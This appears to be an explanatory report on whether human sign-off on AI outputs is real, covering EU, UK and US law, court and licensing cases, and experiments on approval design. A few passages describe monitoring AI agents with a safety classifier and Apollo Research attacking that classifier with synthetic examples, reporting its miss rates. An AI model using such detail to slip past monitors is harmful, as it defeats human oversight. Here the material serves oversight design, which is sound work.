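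None of these oversight duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law postponed the deadlines when it took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first one. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

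### When a decision is "solely" automated

European data protection law has dealt with nominal approval for longer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation can rely on an exception, such as explicit consent, or avoid the rule altogether by having a person make the decision.

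*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes guidance warning that organisations can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying an automated profile without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement.

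In December 2023, the EU's highest court considered a harder case involving SCHUFA, a German company that supplies banks with scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

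The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score could itself be the automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, even though a bank formally decided afterwards. The German court had also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

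Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depends on this factual finding about how banks behaved. A score that banks often overrode might not count as a decision. The test measures how much influence the score has, not how carefully anyone checks it. If the scores are nearly always right, even a careful loan officer will seldom depart from them. The ruling therefore protects people who want an explanation well, but it is a poor guide to whether a bank's staff are doing their job.

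### Uber's reviewers

A Dutch case depended on whether human review had been real. Four Uber drivers lost access to the app, and the income they earned through it, after Uber accused them of fraud. Uber told the court that software had only flagged the suspected fraud, and that two members of its risk team had then made the decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

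On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this account for three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber said the team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. But according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the ban permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The barristers' chambers Fountain Court notes that this overturned the lower court's finding.

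The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court accepted the interview as enough evidence that a person had really been involved.

Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had done in the other three cases, and a written rule telling them to investigate was not enough. The court did not find that the risk team had never looked at those cases. The practical lesson for organisations that rely on human approval is to keep evidence of what the approver considered and how it could have changed the result. An interview is good evidence because it gives the approver information that the software didn't have.

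### Britain and California define human involvement

UK law now counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same words appear in the rules for law enforcement in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, an employer must have a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. A manager who can only hear complaints from rejected applicants therefore doesn't meet the test.

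The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on these rules in March 2026. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations have implemented meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The same reform made automated decisions easier to use. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. A company that may lawfully let software decide should have less reason to fake a human approval. Some reason remains, because the safeguards cost money and strict limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records (Wiggin, *Automated decision-making*).

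California's definition is more specific. Its privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 for software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. To count as human involvement under these rules, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using such software have until January 2027 to comply.

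The second part is the most demanding. An approver who sees only the AI's recommendation and a button can't satisfy it, no matter how long they spend on the decision. As in Europe, a business has an incentive to meet the definition, because the rules on automated decisions don't apply to decisions with real human involvement.

### Doctors who must decide

Several American states have gone further for health insurance and reserved decisions about medical necessity for clinicians. Under a California law in force since January 2025, AI or other software can't deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field must decide, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the insurer's medical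 director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Nebraska only forbids insurers to deny care solely on the basis of an algorithm.

Many states already required a doctor's review when Cigna's doctors were signing denials in batches. Some of the newer laws improve on this by specifying what the doctor must consider. Under California's law, the speed of those signatures would be enough to show that the doctors had not done what was required. Cigna's argument that its software was not AI would also matter less, because the law covers algorithms and other software tools too.

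Cigna customers sued over the batch denials, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. The customers argued that their plans had promised a decision by a medical director but that an algorithm had in effect made it. The judge decided only whether they had a plausible claim and made no finding about what the doctors had done.

States are also adding human review to their own use of AI. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building such rules, and worries that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment". This objection is similar to Green's, but it is weaker against a law like California's, which specifies what the human has to examine.

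### The engineer's seal

American engineers have worked under a stricter test for much longer. A licensed engineer seals drawings and reports before a client or public authority relies on them. The engineer may seal only work that they prepared themselves or that others prepared under their "responsible charge", which means direct control and personal supervision. Reading a finished drawing and finding no mistakes is not enough. State licensing boards can suspend or revoke an engineer's licence for "plan stamping", which means sealing other people's work without having directed it.

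There are exceptions, for example when the original engineer is no longer available. Under the model rules that many states follow, a successor can take over the work but must redo the professional part, including the calculations and building code research. Only work such as drafting can be kept as it is. The successor must also be able to prove they did all this.

A well-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. A late change to the steel rods holding up the walkways had roughly doubled the load on a critical connection, and the engineers approved the change without calculating whether the connection would hold. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, both lost their Missouri licences. Gillum had left the details to Duncan,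 and both men argued that the steel fabricator customarily designs such connections. But Gillum was responsible for making sure the design was sound before he sealed it, and in 1988 an appeals court upheld the finding of gross negligence.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has applied the same principle to AI, in the case of an engineer who used AI tools to write a report and produce design drawings. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the drawings only a general look, and the client then found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the drawings, though it did not object to using AI to produce them.

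This test works best when one person can direct the work from the start. An engineer who chooses the assumptions, runs the AI tool and repeats the important calculations can meet it. Somebody who receives 400 finished outputs a day can't, and would have to stop signing if their profession applied the test strictly.

### Who may sign Linux code

Sign-off has a narrower meaning in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Every change to its core, the kernel, needs a "Signed-off-by" line from the person submitting it. Since 2004 this line has certified that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not that the code works.

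The Linux kernel's rules now forbid AI tools from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally make the certification it represents. The person submitting AI-assisted code must review all of it, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. They should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool.

A separate "Reviewed-by" line provides the assurance. Reviewers who add it state that they have examined the change technically, raised any problems with the author and believe it is sound, though they don't guarantee that it will work. Linux therefore records answerability and assurance on different lines, often signed by different people. Most reviews take place on public mailing lists, so anyone can see what a reviewer asked and how the author replied. A company could copy this arrangement with little effort, and its records would at least show when someone answers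 for a change but no one claims to have examined it.

### What an inspector can check

These tests come from different fields but share most of their elements. An approver should be competent, have the relevant information, have time to use it, be able to refuse, and leave a record. No test described here explicitly requires all five, and time is most often missing.

| Element | Where it appears most clearly | What an inspector can verify |
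|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI Act, engineer's seal | Licences and training, but not alertness on the day |
| Information | California's privacy and insurance laws | Whether the approver had the file and opened it, but not whether they understood it |
| Time | Only by implication | How long the approval took at most, but not how they spent the time |
| Authority to refuse | AI Act, UK and California definitions | Written powers, and whether past refusals stood |
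| A record | Engineer's seal, Linux | That it exists, and whether it holds more than a name and date |

Most of this evidence is better at exposing a sham approval than at confirming a real one. For example, a fast reader at 300 words a minute needs ten minutes to read a 3,000-word report, so an approval 40 seconds after the file was opened can't have followed a full reading. An approval after ten minutes may have, but the reviewer may also have spent that time on something else.

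Organisations often have less evidence than this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows who holds the job but not what they did. The AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs record what the system did, but may not show what the approver read.

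None of the tests measures how many errors the approver catches. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment would have met most of the legal requirements for a real approval, yet they let most of the dangerous commands through.

### Cases about empty approvals

Courts and licensing boards have acted against nominal approvals, but rarely ones involving AI. The Uber ruling is the clearest example involving automated decisions. The drivers, rather than a regulator, brought the case, and the court treated the human review as if it had not happened. The Hyatt case and many smaller plan-stamping cases show that a profession can punish the person who signed, but licensing boards have the advantage that sealing plans without responsible charge is itself a violation, so they can act before a building fails.

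Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply until December 2027, so no case could have been decided under it yet. The Act's exception from labelling has been in force for four months, and no authority appears to have published a penalty for a sham review. National authorities received their enforcement powers only when the labelling rule took effect, and Data Protection Report notes that enforcement also has to wait until each country has set up its authority.

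### Responsibility for the whole process

Some financial regulators doubt that they should require human approval of individual AI outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, consider such approval inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process in which they use AI, as firms would have done before they had AI.

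The low catch rates in the experiments support the officials' doubts. These officials' approach resembles the engineer's responsible charge because it places responsibility on someone with the power to change how the work is done.

An executive who answers for a process can defend it by showing that staff followed the policy, even if the policy was bad. A person wrongly refused a loan also needs someone to reconsider that refusal, which a well-designed process doesn't do unless it gives an employee the job. Data protection law protects the individual applicant, while the financial officials are mainly concerned with the firm's risks, so a bank may well need both a person in charge of the process and people who can overturn individual decisions.

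## How can an approval step be designed to catch more errors?

The person responsible for a whole process can change what approvers see, how many decisions they face and how much effort it takes to reject an output. Some of these changes only make approvers more suspicious, so they stop more errors but also more good work. Changes that help approvers tell wrong outputs from right ones are more valuable, because approvers can then catch more errors without a matching rise in false rejections.

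### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Approvers who see the AI's answer first tend to start from it and look for reasons to depart from it. One remedy is to make them record their own answer before the software shows them the AI's.

Fogliato and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) ran a radiology experiment comparing participants who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's with participants who saw the AI's answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take any longer, but they found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Deciding first therefore seems to make reviewers catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

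Having approvers decide before they see the AI's output is a poor tradeoff if the AI is more accurate than they are. In a trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, 82% when they consulted it after forming their own view and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes earlier research in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but experts who did so also made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

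Even an expert who has already given an answer can be drawn towards the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate after making their own moved an average of 51% of the way towards it. At that average, an expert who first said 40 and then saw an AI estimate of 60 would end up near 50. The AI's estimate had more influence when the experts were short of time.

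A stricter version never shows people the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and had people answer some of the parts without seeing the model's answers. People who saw the model's suggestions improved mainly on questions the model had got right, but this pattern did not appear among people who answered without them. To check a contract summary this way, an approver could look up the penalty in the contract and type it in, and software would compare it with the figure in the summary.

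If reviewers work out their own answer before reading the AI's, the extra time depends on how long the answer is. Looking up one figure takes a minute, but writing a whole report would cancel out the time the AI saved.

### Evidence that the approver can check

Approvers can judge an output more easily if they can see what it is based on. But an AI's explanation is not the same as evidence, as Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed in an experiment with 162 members of the American public. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of why the answer was right.

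The catch rates (*d*) and false rejection rates (*f*) below follow from the reported results. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of correct judgements is 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3*d*, and the share of answers accepted is 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3(1 − *d*). Subtracting the second share from the first gives *d*, and either formula then gives *f*.

| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong among the accepted |
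|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 41% | 2% | 21% |

The explanation was the fastest aid to use but by far the worst for exposing errors. The matching paragraphs showed people where to look but left them to judge the answer, while the explanation included a verdict. People who saw the explanation also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers, although they trusted the explanation no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

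An employer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, because the explanation prevented many false rejections. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and the rates had stayed the same, people with the explanation would have judged 95% of answers correctly while still approving more than half of the wrong ones. People with the full article would have judged 90% correctly.

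The experiment may exaggerate the harm that explanations do, because the researchers instructed the AI to justify each answer but told participants that a different AI would say whether it thought the answer was correct. A fairer explanation might mislead people less. The analysis also left out responses from people who didn't open the evidence, so approvers at work may catch fewer errors than any of these groups. For lists and summaries, accuracy was highest with the full article rather than the paragraphs, probably because a short extract can leave out the fact that the summary missed.

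Lawyers and judges in Los Angeles helped design a more elaborate tool for reviewing default judgments. If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. Court staff have an average of four minutes to check a case file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. In an audit of 188 default judgments the court had granted, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

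Their assistant picks out quotations relevant to each requirement and searches for them in the original file. It discards any quotation it can't find and writes its recommendation from the rest. The reviewer can open the page each quotation came from. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each of them review 12 cases, with or without the assistant. Those who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and 25.9% faster. They gained most when they had to search many pages for a fact. For example, their accuracy in judging whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment, and had sued in time, rose from 78% to 88%.

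Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer sound cases. With the assistant, they caught 82% of the defects that should have blocked a judgment, compared with 73% without it, but each group saw only 11 such cases, so the difference is a single case. They also caught 94% of the cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, compared with 61% without the assistant, though there were only 18 of these.

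The court study can't show how much the citations contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, described by Worledge and colleagues, offers some evidence that pointing people to the source is what helps. Highlighting the relevant parts of legal complaints cut the students' working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work.

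The assistant alone was also nearly as accurate as the students who used it. The students caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. A genuine quotation can still mislead if a later page contradicts it. The method works only for claims that somebody can trace to a document, which rules out most forecasts and many professional judgements.

### Making refusal cheap

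Refusing an output often takes more effort than approving it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra effort in the randomised experiment with 2,784 people that the International AI Safety Report cites. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Some had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure wrong, and the others only had to mark it.

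People who had to supply the right value marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. As a hypothetical example, if the requirement lowered the catch rate by 4 percentage points and the false rejection rate by 10, accuracy would rise by (3 × 10 − 4 × 4)/7 = 2 points.

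Even that small gain is doubtful, because it disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task in a regression. The extra work changed the kind of mistake people made but had no clear effect on how many.

An organisation that fears missed errors more than false alarms should let approvers reject an output with one click and have somebody else correct it. This will lead to more unnecessary rechecking. Approvers also need the authority to reject outputs, as several of the legal tests require.

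Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small to matter. However, people caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of figures that were wrong under the reporting rules, which suggests that they missed errors partly because they didn't understand the rules, and a bonus wouldn't change that.

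### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking for approval less often leaves more time for each decision. A plan can also be easier to judge than a single command because it shows the goal and the main steps together, while an approver who sees only one command may not know what it is for. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than single commands, though not necessarily because they spot more errors.

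Approvers may need help to examine a plan properly. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan and the draft it produced. People asked to examine the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at saying whether there was an error. They did significantly better than people given what-if questions, but not significantly better than those given no prompt.

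Approving only the plan leaves the individual commands unchecked, so organisations should still require separate approval for anything irreversible, such as deleting a folder.

### Automated checks first

Software can check every output and leave people to handle the doubtful ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a tool built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. An approver with 400 outputs to review in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a filter approved 90% of them, the approver would have 12 minutes for each of the remaining 40.

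Errors would also be more common among those 40, which should make them easier to notice. Suppose that 20 of the 400 outputs are wrong and the filter sends 16 of those to the approver. Errors then make up 40% of what the approver sees. If the approver catches three quarters of those 16, that's 12 errors caught, four missed by the approver and four missed by the filter. The overall catch rate is the filter's rate times the approver's, 80% × 75% = 60%, so even a perfect approver couldn't raise the overall rate above 80%.

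The filter's accuracy therefore matters most. Anthropic's classifier caught many more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, but it still missed some. Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack the classifier with synthetic examples, and improvements reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in one session, since repeated blocks suggest the agent is stuck.

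A person who can release whatever the filter stops can mistakenly release actions that it was right to stop. Anthropic prevents this for some actions by designing the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Users who want to send them have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by habit than clicking "approve".

Organisations can also require human approval for certain types of action, which doesn't rely on the AI to detect its own mistakes. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the classifier approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each command by hand when working on live systems. Both accounts come from Anthropic's marketing, so they show ways to divide the work but aren't evidence that doing so catches more errors.

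### Does a second approver help?

Adding another approver did not help catch more errors in the NASA research on simulated flights. Skitka compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs. Both students in each pair had to watch the instruments, though the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the students flying alone, and followed about as many of the automated aid's wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either.

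Teaching students about automation bias and how to avoid it helped them catch more errors. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, so they caught 57% rather than 36%. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and no form of training reduced the number of unannounced events they missed. Bad advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI, but that trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may have helped too.

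Hospitals have much more experience with second approvers, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) covers 5,140 doses that researchers watched nurses give at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. In 92.5% of these cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as by reading out the dose. Only 1% got a fully independent check. The researchers found no significant link between the required double checks and errors, although each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

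When double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check. Nurses may have chosen well, or the more careful ones may have asked for a second check more often. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (Douglass and colleagues, 2018) was a smaller study, a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. All of those who double-checked noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. For a wrong dose, the rates were 33% and 9%, a difference that could have been due to chance. A second check can clearly work, but the way it is usually done in a busy ward may add little.

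The gain also depends on whether the two people miss the same errors. If each catches 60% and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors, so together they will catch 84%. But suppose 30% of the errors are invisible to both, perhaps because both see only the same AI summary, not the original document. To catch 60% overall, each must catch about 86% of the visible errors. Together they catch about 98% of the visible errors, which is only about 69% of all errors. A third approver with the same summary would add less than two points.

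Anthropic's results show that the human testers' misses overlapped with the classifier's. If the misses had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, but they refused only six.

Checkers of different kinds may be less likely to miss the same errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that they would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The AI's mistakes may have looked stranger to them than another radiologist's. Deference to colleagues may not be the main reason, because the researchers concealed who had done the first reading in about half of the cases.

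An organisation that pays for a second approver should give that person different evidence or a different task, and hide the first approver's verdict from them. One approver could check the figures against the original documents while the other looks for omissions. If both just read and sign the same draft, the organisation pays as much and will probably catch fewer errors.

### Proof of understanding

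Another approach is to make people show that they understand what they have signed. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this with paper authors for its 2027 meeting. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes for each paper, in which at least one author appears and explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

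An author who has to explain a proof has a good reason to work through it, and may find a gap by doing so. The author could instead rehearse an explanation written by AI, but follow-up questions in a live conversation would make that harder. Even an author who understands a proof can't be sure that it is right. STOC's stated aim is to make sure that authors can present their results, and reviewers still judge correctness from the paper.

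The committee calls its new rules experiments, and it won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so nobody knows yet whether the videos help. Watching a 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 submissions STOC lists would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members.

A manager could pick one approved output a week and ask the approver to explain, without notes, where its main figure came from and what would have led them to reject it. This takes five minutes, and approvers who know they could be asked have a reason to read the source.

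### Seeded errors

Unlike the changes above, planting known errors in the work lets an organisation measure how many errors its own approvers catch. Airports use software that inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener has reported or missed the weapon, the software reveals that it was a test. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener, and screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would.

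Seeding errors may improve checking as well as measure it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Seeded errors can also make careful checking worthwhile when the AI rarely makes mistakes, as Yin and colleagues proposed.

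Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems with Reliance Drills*, suggest drills that test whether staff recognise deliberate mistakes in AI advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, recommend studies with planted errors to see whether people verify a language model's output. These are proposals, and there is little evidence yet on how well such drills work in an office.

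Seeding takes extra work, because somebody has to invent the errors and the approver spends time on work that nobody needs. A seeded error that the approver misses could reach a customer or patient, so the software has to remove it automatically. Staff may also resent secret tests, especially if managers use them to punish people, so an organisation should tell approvers that it plants errors, but not where.

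### A plan for one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day for 400 AI outputs, of which 36 are high-stakes. Giving every output 72 seconds would mean checking none of them properly. The reviewer could instead spend the day like this:

| Work | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes outputs | 36 | 10 | 360 |
| Seeded errors mixed in with them | 4 | 10 | 40 |
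| Random sample of the other 364 outputs | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Remaining outputs | 344 | 0 | 0 |

After 25 working days, the reviewer has seen 100 seeded errors. If they caught 60, the estimated catch rate is 60%. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 10 points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. This is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything, but not to rank two careful reviewers, because with 100 seeded errors each, a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

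The plan leaves 344 outputs a day unread, 86% of the total. The organisation should record these as released without review and not put the reviewer's name on them. If 2% of them are wrong, about seven errors go out every day. The random sample won't stop many errors, but it can reveal a sudden failure. If a faulty update made 20% of the routine outputs wrong and the reviewer noticed 60% of the errors in the sample, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one on the first day. With only 2% wrong, the chance would be about 21%.

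The 60% in that calculation is a guess, because the seeded errors measure only the ten-minute checks. A four-minute check probably catches fewer errors, but the organisation would have to plant errors in the random sample as well to find out. Seeded errors don't measure false rejections, so a second person would also need to recheck some of the rejected outputs.

Somebody also has to choose the 36 high-stakes outputs. If the AI chooses the ones it is least confident about, its confident mistakes will go unreviewed. Choosing by consequence is safer, for example by reviewing every payment above a certain amount.

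The most serious doubt about seeded errors is whether they resemble real ones. People who invent errors tend to think of wrong digits and swapped names, while a language model may leave out an important exception or misapply a rule in fluent prose. The mix of errors can change the measured catch rate. At the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers would catch 77% of a set with 90% misspelt numbers and 10% rule errors, but 36% of a set with the reverse mix, even if they checked both equally carefully.

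The organisation can make the seeded errors more realistic by reusing mistakes that its AI system made and that customer complaints or failed code later revealed. It should keep adding new ones, because a new model may make different mistakes. The collection will still leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which may be the ones approvers are worst at catching.
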